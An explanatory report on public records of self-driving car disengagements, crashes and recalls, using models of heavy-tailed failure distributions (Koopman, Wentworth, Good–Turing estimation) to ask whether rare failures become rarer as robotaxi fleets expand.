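# Trends in self-driving car disengagements and crashes, and whether rare failures are dying out

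## What do the records count, and what would a shrinking long tail look like in them?

A self-driving car can do all the driving, at least on some roads and in some conditions, without a person steering or watching. Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. At Level 2, which many new cars offer, the system steers and brakes but the driver must stay alert. At Level 4, nobody has to be ready to take over as long as the car stays within set limits. No car has yet reached Level 5, which would mean driving itself in all conditions. The best-known Level 4 cars are Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, San Francisco in 2022 and Los Angeles in 2023, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a release from the Insurance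 Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research group.

Companies have had to report the failures of self-driving cars to California since 2014 and to the federal government since 2021. Few other AI systems have such a long public record of real-world mistakes. The record offers evidence on whether unexpected failures become steadily rarer as driving systems improve, or whether each new city, season or type of road brings new ones.

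### Supervised testing, driverless service and the long tail

California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, driverless testing, and deployment, which covers paid service to the public. A safety driver sits at the wheel, watches the road and the system, and takes over when needed. A driverless car has no safety driver, but it can request remote assistance when the right action is unclear. The remote assistant gives advice and does not steer or brake. If the car cannot continue, it should bring itself to a stable stop. Under rules the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must take these stages in order, with 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary-sized vehicles.

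Whether a car has a safety driver affects how its mistakes are recorded. Most mistakes end in a takeover when a safety driver is at the wheel, but without one, the same mistake may cause a crash, leave the car stopped in a traffic lane, or have no effect that anyone outside the company hears about.

Every system has an operating domain, meaning the places, road types, speeds and weather in which it may drive itself. The domain might be a few dozen square miles of one city, with no freeways and no snow. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) points out that older safety engineering could rely on a human operator to keep a system within its domain, as when a pilot declines to fly into a storm. A driverless car has to do this itself, and it needs a safe response when an unforeseen event pushes it outside its domain at short notice.

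Even inside the domain, roads produce odd situations. Koopman and Widen collect several from robotaxi operations:

- A robotaxi followed a long bus with a pivot in the middle. Its software tracked the front half, ignored the back half, and drove into the back half.
- Another drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete.
- Robotaxis have dragged downed power lines and emergency tape along the street.

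Each of these is a surprise, meaning a situation that a driving system was not prepared for and handles wrongly, whether or not a crash follows. A human driver might never meet any of the three, but there are so many rare situations like them that together they make up a notable share of what a driver meets. These situations are called the long tail. The tail is heavy if it contains so many very rare kinds of situation that most remain unseen even after enormous mileage. In that case, fixing every failure seen so far may do little to prevent future ones.

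To count surprises by type, someone has to sort them into kinds of failure, each a group of mistakes that share a cause or setting, such as passing stopped school buses. The sorting takes judgement. The crash with the articulated bus could be a failure with articulated vehicles, or one instance of a broader weakness in tracking objects that the sensors detect as two pieces. Defining kinds more broadly makes new ones look rarer, so any claim that new kinds are running out depends partly on how broadly the person making it defines them.

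### The four public records

A disengagement occurs when automated driving ends during a test because the technology failed or safety required a human to take over. California required every holder of a testing permit to report its disengagements and test mileage annually, for the year from 1 December to 30 November. The reports published in February 2026 cover more than 9 million test miles, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). They omit simulation, private roads, driving in other states and, most importantly, everything under a deployment permit. When a company moves its cars from testing to paid service, their miles therefore no longer appear in these reports. The DMV warns that it did not design the reports for comparing companies.

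California abolished disengagement reports in April 2026. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they included precautionary and routine takeovers and gave no "meaningful safety insights". California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* replaces them with reports of takeovers that follow a system failure, driverless cars that get stuck, miles driven, and hard braking. To count as hard braking, the car must lose at least 3 metres per second of speed, decelerating at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a road with a limit of 35 miles per hour or more. Monthly filing began on 26 August 2026, and the first quarterly reports from deployed fleets were due on 30 September, according to California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). The new series is too short to show a trend and can't be joined to the old one.

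**California collision reports.** Companies testing in the state had 10 days to report any collision that caused injury, death or property damage of any amount. California DMV (2026) had received 915 such reports by 9 January 2026. Since 28 April 2026, companies have instead sent the state a copy of their federal crash report, on the federal timetable. The requirement now covers deployed cars as well as test cars.

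**Federal crash reports.** The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls, issued its Standing General Order in 2021. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report crashes on public roads if the automated system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Because of the 30-second window, a company must still report a crash if its system handed back control just before impact. A car can count as involved without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed to someone else's collision.

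Companies must report a crash involving a car at Level 3 or above within five days if someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or any vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. Lesser crashes go into a monthly report. For Level 2 systems, companies only have to file the five-day reports, and towing alone doesn't trigger one, so these systems' minor crashes never reach the database.

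Before the 2025 amendment, any property damage was enough for an incident to count as a lesser crash. Now the expected damage must exceed $1,000, unless the automated car was the only vehicle involved or struck another vehicle or object. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, from the law firm Sidley, explains that a crash no longer counts if another vehicle hits the automated car, does less than $1,000 of damage and causes nothing more serious. IIHS illustrates the old rule with a car scraping its undercarriage as it turns into a parking lot. Under the order's wording, a scrape that causes damage still seems to be reportable, because no other vehicle was involved.

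The dropped category could be large. *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots in 970 California Autonomous Vehicle Crash Reports* (Alam, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to sort California's collision reports from October 2014 to March 2026. The largest group, 266 reports (27.4%), was rear-end crashes in which the automated car was stopped. An unknown share of those did under $1,000 of damage, though the sensors on these cars are so expensive that even a light knock can exceed that amount. A fall in raw federal counts after June 2025 is therefore not evidence of better driving until someone removes the same minor crashes from the earlier years. California now takes the federal form, so the state's count has the same gap from April 2026.

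**Recall filings.** A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA, regardless of the crash-reporting rules. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* also requires the company to send the state a copy of the defect report the same day. For a driving system, the remedy is usually a software update, so the filing is often called a "software recall". According to Koopman and Widen, NHTSA identifies a defect by looking for a specific behaviour or design flaw that it can tie to a pattern of harmful events, and has not historically asked whether the vehicle is safer overall than a human driver. Recalls are therefore a poor measure of overall safety, since a fleet that crashes far less often than people do can still face one over how it behaves around school buses. But they are the closest thing to a public list of failure types, because each filing groups incidents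 by cause.

These counts cannot be turned into rates without mileage, which NHTSA does not collect. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning tool for defects that is not currently built for comparing systems, and declines to add mileage because of the burden. Waymo is the only company that publishes how many miles its cars drive with no human driver inside, which it calls rider-only miles. IIHS notes that outsiders cannot work out how often any other driverless service's cars crash. California's new quarterly filings require mileage from deployed fleets, but only for driving in that state.

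A fair comparison with human drivers has to account for differences in reporting. The human benchmark is the estimated crash rate of human drivers on comparable roads, based largely on police reports, which miss about half of all crashes. Self-driving companies report much more fully, and face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day. IIHS researchers reviewed the federal reports for 2021 to 2024 and removed hundreds of redundant records. They judged that only 22% of the 736 distinct public-road crashes with the automation engaged were serious enough that a person would probably have called the police.

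### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

People who say that self-driving cars are "getting safer" or "still making strange mistakes" are often talking about different numbers.

One measure is the rate of all failures per mile in a fixed operating domain, such as the same Phoenix streets under the same speed limits, year after year. The domain has to stay fixed because results differ by place. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below the human benchmark in Phoenix and 35% below it in San Francisco, so a company could improve its overall figure just by driving more in Phoenix. The failure rate over only the newest miles, called the marginal rate, shows a change sooner than an average over all miles so far, which still includes the old ones.

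Another measure is how often a fleet fails in a way it never has before. This rate can stay flat while the overall failure rate falls sharply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one common kind of failure happens 10 times per million miles, and that a hundred rare kinds, none yet seen, each happen once per hundred million miles. The rare kinds together add one failure per million miles, for a total of 11. If engineers eliminate the common kind, the total falls by 91%, but new kinds still appear about once per million miles.

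Failures also differ in how much harm they do. In 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and pulled over to the side of the road with the pedestrian trapped underneath. A crash count includes this as one entry. By contrast, the San Francisco Fire Department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen note that none definitively led to injury, though delay at an emergency is itself a risk. The federal reporting tiers give a rough scale of harm, since crashes involving deaths, hospital visits or airbags are reported within five days and those that only dent panels are reported monthly. The tiers don't cover a robotaxi that blocks a fire engine without a collision.

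### Two hypotheses and what each predicts

The optimistic hypothesis is that surprises become steadily rarer as systems improve. There are decent reasons to expect this. Every car in a fleet runs the same software, so a lesson from one street reaches all of them, and a system that has learned how vehicles move in general may cope with an articulated bus even if it has never encountered one. ISO 21448, an industry standard, builds on a similar expectation. It calls for developers to test repeatedly and shrink the set of unknown hazardous situations until the remaining risk is acceptable.

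The rival hypothesis is that expansion keeps producing new surprises. There is no complete list of situations a car can meet on the road, and each new city, climate or speed range adds its own. California's rules allow for this possibility, so good results in existing areas are not enough for a company to expand. A company needs fresh approval to deploy in a new area, on a new type of road, or at a top speed more than 15 miles per hour higher, and for ordinary-sized vehicles it must first drive at least 25,000 test miles across the intended domain.

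| | Better systems make surprises rarer | Expansion keeps supplying new ones |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per mile in a fixed domain | Fall, and go on falling in the newest miles | May also fall, as engineers fix whatever recurs there |
| New kinds of failure | Slow down per mile, with fewer at each launch than at the last | Come in bursts after each expansion, with later bursts about as large as earlier ones |
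| Harm | Falls at least as fast as the number of failures | Can jump without warning, since nobody has tested the system on the failure that causes it |

The top row hardly separates the two possibilities, because a falling crash rate in Phoenix is expected under both. Unfortunately, that rate is also what the public records measure best. The middle row is the real test, and the evidence for it has to come from recalls, investigations and individual incidents. Evidence for the bottom row accumulates slowly because the worst outcomes are so rare.

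Raw failure counts can't show whether the failure rate is falling, because they also depend on how far the fleet drives. A fleet that halves its failure rate while driving ten times as far will have five times as many failures and five times as many videos of them.

Both hypotheses can also be partly true. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that failures in a company's established cities fall from 4 to 2 per million miles, while cities it has just entered start at 6. If the new cities account for a quarter of the miles, the fleet-wide rate falls from 4 to 3, which looks like steady progress. If they account for half, the rate stays at 4 and the cars seem not to have improved, though they are just as good as in the first case. Only a breakdown of the rate by place, and by how long the company has driven there, would show that the cars are equally good.

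## Why might fixing every observed failure leave the failure rate almost unchanged?

Companies improve self-driving cars partly by driving them, looking at what went wrong and fixing it. How much this lowers the failure rate depends on how many kinds of failure there are and how often each one occurs. Two systems with the same failure rate today can improve by very different amounts after the same amount of repair.

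### Koopman's two systems

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated this in *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), a talk at a NASA workshop. Two driving systems each meet one surprise per million miles:

- The short-list system has 100 kinds of surprise, each arriving once per 100 million miles.
- The long-list system has 100,000 kinds, each arriving once per 100 billion miles.

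Both then drive a billion miles, which Koopman puts at about 25 round trips on every road in the world. Engineers fix each kind of failure the first time it appears.

In the short-list system, each kind of surprise should come up about ten times in a billion miles. The chance that a given kind stays hidden is e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, so the engineers almost certainly find and fix all 100 kinds, leaving the car with almost no surprises. In the long-list system, each kind has only a 1% chance of coming up in the same distance. The engineers find and fix about 995 kinds, leaving about 99,005. The average distance between surprises rises only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million. The car would have to drive about 69 billion miles for these fixes to halve its original rate of surprises.

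The long-list engineers made 995 fixes, while the short-list engineers made only 100. A growing number of fixes is therefore weak evidence that a car is getting safer, and it may be a bad sign if the problems fixed are all different.

Simulation does not easily solve this problem, since it tests only what engineers have thought of or recorded. Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, imagine a developer with 10 million miles of road testing, 100 million miles of recorded driving, and 10 billion simulated miles built from the recordings. If a kind of event happens once per 100 million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that the recordings don't contain it, in which case the simulator has nothing to build it from.

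Koopman did not show that real roads resemble the long-list system. The slide about the real world has a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution", and *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a related position paper, says only in its abstract that a heavy tail "could" defeat a process of driving, failing and fixing. Koopman is more confident in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, which calls the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes and doubts that companies will solve the problem by training in the foreseeable future.

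### How fast the remaining rate falls

Real kinds of failure do not all share one rate. Suppose that kind i arrives at random, rᵢ times per mile on average, and that engineers remove it for good when they first see it. The chance that it has not yet appeared after m miles is exp(−rᵢm). Adding up over all kinds gives the expected remaining rate, R, and the expected number of kinds seen, K:

R(m) = Σ rᵢ exp(−rᵢm)

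K(m) = Σ [1 − exp(−rᵢm)]

If the model were true, the marginal rate would measure R. Common kinds of failure drop out of the sum early, and an extremely rare kind adds almost nothing by itself. After m miles, the kinds that individually contribute most are those that occur about once every m miles. As mileage grows from a million to a billion, the largest individual contributions therefore shift from once-in-a-million-mile failures to once-in-a-billion-mile failures. Whether the rate keeps falling depends on how many kinds of failure there are at each level of rarity.

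A standard way to describe this is a power law, in which the density of kinds of failure with rate r is proportional to r^(−1−a), for some a between 0 and 1. A larger a means a heavier tail. If a = 0.5, kinds that are ten times rarer are about 3 times as numerous, so together they cause about a third as many failures. If a = 0.9, they are about 8 times as numerous and together cause nearly 80% as many failures.

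With this density, the sum for R becomes an integral of r^(−a) exp(−rm) over all rates. Substituting u = rm moves the mileage m outside the integral, which shows that the remaining rate falls as m^(a−1) once m is large. The number of kinds of failure seen grows as m^a. *Notes on the occupancy problem with infinitely many boxes* (Gnedin, Hansen and Pitman, 2007) proves both results for balls thrown at infinitely many boxes, where each box stands for a kind of failure and each ball for an event.

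| Tail | Remaining rate after 100 times the mileage | Kinds seen after 100 times the mileage | Extra mileage needed to cut the rate tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| a close to 0 | About 1% of what it was | Only slightly more | About 10 times |
| a = 0.5 | 10% of what it was | 10 times as many | 100 times |
| a = 0.9 | 63% of what it was | 63 times as many | 10 billion times |

At a = 0.5, progress is slow but real. At a = 0.9, a company could drive a hundred times as far and fix 63 times as many kinds of failure, and its car would still fail almost two-thirds as often as before. The average failure rate over all miles so far, K(m)/m, equals R(m)/a, so at a = 0.5 a company that reports its lifetime average is reporting twice its current car's failure rate.

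Small changes in the exponent make very large differences to forecasts. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) applies a power law of this type to an illustrative target that requires a two-million-fold reduction. Reaching it would take 4 trillion miles if a is 0.5, and about 10^21 miles if a is 0.7. According to the paper, faster learning could improve the exponent over time.

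Nobody knows the right value of a for driving, but ordinary software offers some evidence. In a large program under test, the chance of a failure on the next test tends to be roughly inversely proportional to the number of tests so far, which corresponds to a value of a near 0. Adams found this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems, and Brady, Anderson and Ball later set out to explain it in *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (1999). Adams's data suggest that a is near 0.5 for the more common bugs and near 0 for the rarer ones. *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016) assumes a similarly light tail, in which each fault's rate is a fixed fraction of the one before.

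If driving were like that, a hundredfold increase in mileage would improve reliability roughly a hundredfold. That is still demanding, because a program that must run 10,000 hours between failures needs at least 10,000 hours of testing. But it isn't obvious that driving is like that. Brady and colleagues' result depends on an operating system having a finite stock of bugs, even if a large one. New objects that nobody had in mind when they collected the training data, such as electric scooters, keep appearing on the road.

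*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) fits growth curves to California's disengagements, but a curve that fits past disengagements may not predict later ones. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns against trusting reliability-growth models in advance. Software updates and changing environments can violate common assumptions in reliability statistics, such as that the failure rate is constant and that failures on different miles are independent.

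### What expansion does to the curve

So far the list of kinds has stayed the same. Suppose that after m₀ miles a company widens its operating domain and so adds a batch of new kinds. The old kinds have had m miles in which to show themselves, and the new ones only m − m₀. The remaining rate becomes

R(m) = Σ(old) rᵢ exp(−rᵢm) + Σ(new) rⱼ exp(−rⱼ(m − m₀))

The table below gives an invented example with a = 0.5. There are 10 surprises per million miles after the first million miles, and the rate falls to 1 by 100 million miles, when the company expands. One column adds a batch as large as the original list, with the same spread of rates, and another adds a batch a tenth as large.

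| Million miles driven | No expansion | Equal batch added at 100 | Batch a tenth as large added at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 100 (just before expansion) | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 |

The car needs about 355 million more miles to return to its pre-expansion rate after the equal batch, and about 41 million after the smaller one. If the company adds an equal batch every 100 million miles, the rate just before each new expansion rises from 1.0 to 1.7, 2.3 and 2.8, even though engineers fix every failure they see. With the smaller batches, it falls to about 0.7 and then levels off.

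These figures are for the case where the new kinds of failure can appear on any later mile, as they might if the company raised its top speed everywhere. If it opens in one new city instead, they can appear only on miles driven there, so the fleet-wide failure rate rises less, but the fleet takes longer to find them.

Brady and colleagues describe the same effect in software. Debugging removes only the bugs that the tests happen to trigger, and a change in how people use the program can trigger the rest. They report that when one team passes a "tested" program to another, the new testers often quickly find several important bugs. Driving a system for years in Phoenix may likewise reveal little about the failures that only snow would trigger. The number of new failures in each new domain measures how much of what the system learned in the old one carries over.

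### Estimating how much is still unseen

A company can find out which of Koopman's systems it has without driving a billion miles. The Good–Turing estimator, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, estimates the chance that the next failure will be of a kind not yet seen. The estimate is the number of kinds that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of failures in it. If a log of 200 failures has 30 kinds that appear only once, the estimate is 15%.

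The expected number of kinds of failure seen exactly once after m miles is Σ rᵢm exp(−rᵢm), which is m times R(m). Dividing the number of kinds seen once by the mileage therefore estimates the remaining failure rate without any assumption about a. Under the power law, the share of observed kinds that have appeared exactly once also gives a quick estimate of a, because Gnedin and colleagues show that this share approaches a as the log grows.

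Suppose Koopman's two systems drive a billion miles with nobody fixing anything, and both fail at the same rate, with about 1,000 surprises each. In the short-list log, nearly every kind of surprise appears several times, so the estimated chance that the next one is new is practically zero. In the long-list log, about 990 kinds appear only once, so the estimate is 99%. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the worst-case mean squared error is below 0.618 divided by the sample size. With 1,000 surprises, that is a typical error of at most about 2.5 percentage points.

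This is harder to apply to a real fleet because, if every fix works, no kind of failure enters the log twice, and every entry is a one-off under either system. The company has to keep counting repeats, for instance by checking whether a new incident would have made the old software fail in the same way as an earlier one.

Counting kinds of failure also requires deciding how to define a kind. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show how much this matters with data from motion sensors worn on the body. When they described each five-second window by activity alone, they had 14 states. Adding the tilt of the sensor made 44, and adding the intensity of movement made 78. Each finer description of the same data left more of the probability in states with few examples. With a still finer description, about 95% of the probability lay in states with fewer than five examples.

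The best definition of a new kind of failure here may be one that existing fixes would not have prevented. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) propose this definition as one option in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. Their method estimates the chance of a new kind of failure, and lets developers check the estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough. They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with AI coding agents. For this trial they used 538 fixed categories of failure, built with the help of a language model. The chance that the next session would contain a failure from an unseen category began at around 15% and fell slowly to below 10%. The method needed 3,045 sessions on average to certify that the chance was under 10%.

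Li and colleagues also describe a limiting case in which 5% of sessions fail and every failure is unique, so testing never lowers the chance of a new one. Their guarantee assumes that the chance of an unseen failure never rises as testing continues, which is reasonable for a fixed mix of tasks. But moving a car to a new city can raise that chance, and nobody can tell by how much from the old city's log. The guarantee also can't cap expected harm if an event too rare to sample could do unlimited damage, because no method based on sampling can.

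### Why one sighting may not be enough

In the model, engineers can fix a failure permanently after seeing it once. This is optimistic, because a system that learns from data may need many examples. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that dangerous events are so rare that most driving data contain almost no information about them, which makes learning hard even for a developer with a lot of data.

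A neural network learns by adjusting its parameters in small steps, and the direction of each step, the gradient, is an average over many examples. Liu and Feng assume that the safety-related contributions from ordinary driving cancel out in this average but still add noise. If dangerous moments make up a fraction p of the data, the variance of the gradient estimated from all the data is at least 1/p times the variance of an estimate that ignores ordinary driving. When p is one in a million, a developer who trains on everything needs at least a million times as many examples to get the same precision. Their result also assumes that individual gradients are about as large in ordinary driving as in dangerous moments, which Liu and Feng think is most plausible early in training.

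This suggests training only on the dangerous moments, but someone first has to find them. Crashes are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car did the right thing. Liu and Feng suggest that roadside sensors and communication between vehicles could instead make dangerous situations less common, or that a system could reason from ordinary driving to rare events. People seem to do this, since learners usually have less than 100 hours of practice.

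### Wentworth's argument

In *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes the stronger claim that fixing problems as they come up cannot handle long tails at all.

One example is a fire insurer that takes in $2.5 million a month. Claims of around $5 million come about once a year, and claims of around $25 million about once a decade. In general, claims of around N million dollars come every N^1.5 months. Read as a probability density, this gives a distribution in which every claim is finite but the average claim is infinite. If the insurer learns to prevent the yearly fires and then the once-a-decade ones, it eliminates 95% of fires, but its expected loss is still infinite. It also loses the smaller fires that served as warnings.

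Readers objected that an insurer's liability is capped, so the average loss cannot be infinite. Wentworth agreed that losses are usually bounded and said that the problem normally comes from the number of unrelated rare events. In the essay's second example, a car has 100 subsystems, and any six of them can interact to cause a new problem. Wentworth counts 100^6, or a trillion, places where something can go wrong. If 30% of the car's problems are of this sort, engineers could spend millions of hours on them without noticeably reducing them.

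A trillion is too high because it counts the same six subsystems in every possible order. There are about 1.2 billion distinct sets of six, still far too many to fix individually. In the model, this is the long-list system with an even longer list. Engineers can remove the other 70% of problems, but the failure rate then stops falling at 30% of its starting value.

However, the number of possible failures does not determine that 30%. As one reader pointed out, a system can have many possible failures and still rarely fail. A billion possible interactions might together cause one failure per thousand miles or one per billion miles. Another reader accepted the long tail but questioned how much of it matters, since a product becomes useful once its failure rate drops below some threshold, and ordinary testing achieves that in some fields. Koopman similarly argues in a later essay that companies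 need to catch only enough edge cases to make the remaining risk acceptable. This objection is compatible with the model, but whether the failure rate can get low enough before it levels off depends on numbers that Wentworth does not provide.

### When one fix covers many kinds

The main reply to both Koopman's example and Wentworth's argument is that a system that generalises can learn about many kinds of failure from one. This contradicts the model's assumption that a kind of failure goes away only after it has occurred. For example, what the system learns from an articulated bus might also apply to logging trucks and carnival floats.

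Koopman's numbers show how much this could achieve. Take the long-list system and suppose that its 100,000 kinds fall into equal groups with a shared cause, so that fixing one kind fixes its whole group:

| Kinds removed by each fix | Miles per surprise after a billion miles |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 million |
| 10 | 1.1 million |
| 100 | 2.7 million |
| 1,000 | About 22 billion |

When each fix covers 1,000 kinds of failure, the long-list system becomes the short-list one, even though the road hasn't changed. Whether the tail is heavy therefore depends partly on the car, because what counts as a separate kind depends on how much each fix covers. Going from 1 kind per fix to 10 achieves almost nothing, while going from 100 to 1,000 nearly eliminates the problem. A long period of disappointing progress could therefore come just before a rapid improvement, or it could continue.

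Wentworth argues that rare problems differ from one another, so fixing one leaves the rest. Koopman's example suggests why this might be true even for a car that recognises every object in view. When a pedestrian rests a hand on a stop sign's fixed pole, the car should stop, wait if the person wants to cross, and then go. When a construction worker holds a stop sign on a loose pole, the car should stay put until the worker turns the sign round. A person, a pole and a stop sign are all in the training data, but the right behaviour depends on how they combine. The disagreement, which can't be settled mathematically, is about whether one general understanding of roads covers most such combinations or whether the car has to learn each one separately.

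### When caution makes a surprise harmless

A car can also get through a situation it does not understand, since slowing down, leaving more room or stopping is often enough. A commenter on Wentworth's essay noted that human drivers fall back on rules such as "don't hit things", which work even when the driver doesn't know exactly what the thing is. Sometimes even a mistake is harmless. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes an unfamiliar sign requiring it to stop for a different sign that also requires it to stop.

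General caution also contradicts the assumption that every unfamiliar situation ends in failure until engineers have dealt with it. Each rᵢ is the rate at which the car meets a situation multiplied by the chance that it handles the situation wrongly. Caution lowers that chance for every kind of situation, including kinds nobody has seen. If caution works nine times out of ten, the long-list system starts at one surprise failure per 10 million miles, before engineers have fixed anything.

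Koopman's 2018 talk includes a similar design. A complicated "doer", which may use machine learning, drives the car. A much simpler "checker" has conservative safety limits and takes over when the car is about to exceed them. The engineers then only have to prove that the checker works.

Cautious driving slows the discovery of unfamiliar situations when engineers investigate only failures. If nine in ten of these situations pass without a failure, engineers will take ten times as long to discover each kind of situation as they would if they investigated every encounter. This is one reason to record near misses too. Koopman and Wagner argue that if near misses are much more common than crashes, a company that investigates them can gain confidence in its cars faster than losses accumulate.

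The car also has to be cautious at the right moment. A car that brakes for every odd shadow endangers the traffic behind it, and one that stops in a live lane may make things worse. Above all, the car has to detect that something is wrong. A checker that relies on the same faulty perception as the rest of the system won't protect a pedestrian the sensors have missed. People often sense that a situation is strange and slow down before they know why, but Koopman warns in a later essay that machine learning tends to be overconfident in these cases, and an overconfident car will neither slow down nor call for remote assistance.

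## What do California's disengagement reports show?

Each of California's disengagement reports covers only the latest twelve months, so dividing a company's test miles by its disengagements gives roughly its recent distance between disengagements, rather than an average over all its testing. If rare failures are dying out, that distance should keep growing. If harder roads bring new failures, it should shrink when a company starts testing on them. Both patterns appear in the reports, but the distance also changes when test drivers intervene less readily or a company revises what it counts as a disengagement.

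### The figures from 2016 to 2025

The table shows miles per disengagement for Waymo, Cruise and two smaller companies, in reporting years ending on 30 November. The smaller companies are Zoox, a robotaxi developer that Amazon bought in 2020, and Nuro, which started with delivery vehicles and is now Uber's partner in a planned robotaxi service. The number of disengagements is in brackets where available, and dashes mark years without a figure.

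| Year | Waymo | Cruise | Zoox | Nuro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5,128 | — | — | — |
| 2017 | 5,595 | — | 160 (14) | — |
| 2018 | 11,017 | 5,205 (86) | about 1,900 | — |
| 2019 | 13,219 | 12,221 | 1,596 | 2,022 (34) |
| 2020 | 29,945 (21) | 28,520 (27) | 1,627 (63) | 5,034 (11) |
| 2021 | about 7,900 (292) | about 42,000 (20 or 21) | about 7,800 (20) | — |
| 2022 | about 17,000 | about 96,000 (9) | — | — |
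| 2023 | 17,311 (212) | none in 583,624 miles | 177,602 (4) | — |
| 2024 | below 19,234 | — | below 60,682 | 2,044 (103) |
| 2025 | 19,234 (174) | — | 60,682 (20) | 646 (244) |

These figures come from the companies' reports to the DMV, mostly as tabulated by journalists and analysts. *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing* (Crowe, 2021) gives the figures for 2019 and 2020, and *Autonomous vehicles drove more than 9M miles in California in 2023* (The Robot Report, 2024) gives those for 2023. The last two rows rely on *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from Consumer Watchdog, which is campaigning against Uber's plans, though the release's averages match the mileages and counts it prints. For 2024, it reports only that Waymo and Zoox did worse than in 2025, so their figures for that year are upper limits. Zoox's 2018 figure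 is an estimate from its 2019 rate and a two-year total.

The average American drives about 13,500 miles a year, according to *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019). A car driven that far would have had a reportable disengagement slightly more than once a year at Waymo's 2018 rate, and about once every 17 months at its 2025 rate.

Some of the jumps in miles per disengagement are due to small counts. If disengagements arrive at random, Waymo's 21 in 2020 are consistent with a true average of about 20,000 to 48,000 miles per disengagement. Zoox's four in 2023 are consistent with about 69,000 to 650,000 miles, and its 20 in 2025 with about 39,000 to 99,000. Those ranges overlap, so Zoox's apparent decline after 2023 may be partly luck. In 2021, AutoX and DiDi reached the top three with one disengagement each, in about 50,000 and 41,000 miles. IDTechEx's *California DMV Disengagement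 Stats Are In* (2022) points out that one more would have halved AutoX's figure. But Waymo's fall in 2021 and Nuro's in 2025 are far too large to be chance.

Waymo's figures give very different estimates of *a*, the exponent that measures how heavy the tail is, depending on the year the comparison ends. Waymo's cars had driven 4 million miles nationwide by the start of 2018, according to a Waymo blog post (2019), and 20 million by early 2020, according to VentureBeat's *California DMV releases latest batch of autonomous vehicle disengagement reports*. Between 2017 and 2019, miles per disengagement rose from 5,595 to 13,219, which would put *a* near 0.5. Ending the comparison in 2020 instead puts *a* near 0, which in the model means the car will soon have few surprises left. Ending it in 2021 puts *a* at about 0.8 or higher, which means the car will barely improve.

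### What happened when the figures got worse

Waymo's disengagements per mile nearly quadrupled in 2021, while its test mileage rose from about 629,000 to 2.3 million. Hawkins reports in *Fewer robot cars are driving more miles in California* that Waymo attributed the higher disengagement rate to a new vehicle in its fleet, the electric Jaguar I-Pace. But IDTechEx noted that Waymo had also done much more of its testing in San Francisco, and speculated that the city's dense traffic, cyclists and pedestrians had proved very difficult.

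If Waymo drove as many miles under its old conditions as it did in 2020, with the same disengagement rate, the additional 1.7 million miles would account for about 271 of the 292 disengagements, or one every 6,200 miles. That is about five times the rate under the old conditions and close to Waymo's rate in 2017. On this reading, much of what the system had learned did not carry over to the new conditions, but the totals can't show whether the streets or the car caused the additional disengagements.

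Cruise is a useful comparison because it did all its California testing in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal. Its co-founder Kyle Vogt wrote that its cars met challenging situations there up to 46 times more often than in other places where companies tested (reported in an earlier Claims Journal article, 2018). Cruise's miles per disengagement more than doubled in 2019, 2020 and 2022, and rose by nearly half in 2021. Both hypotheses predict improvement in a fixed domain, but the expansion hypothesis also predicts Waymo's setback, which came as Waymo expanded in San Francisco while Cruise was still improving there. This is the best evidence for the expansion hypothesis in the disengagement figures, though the new vehicle could also explain the setback.

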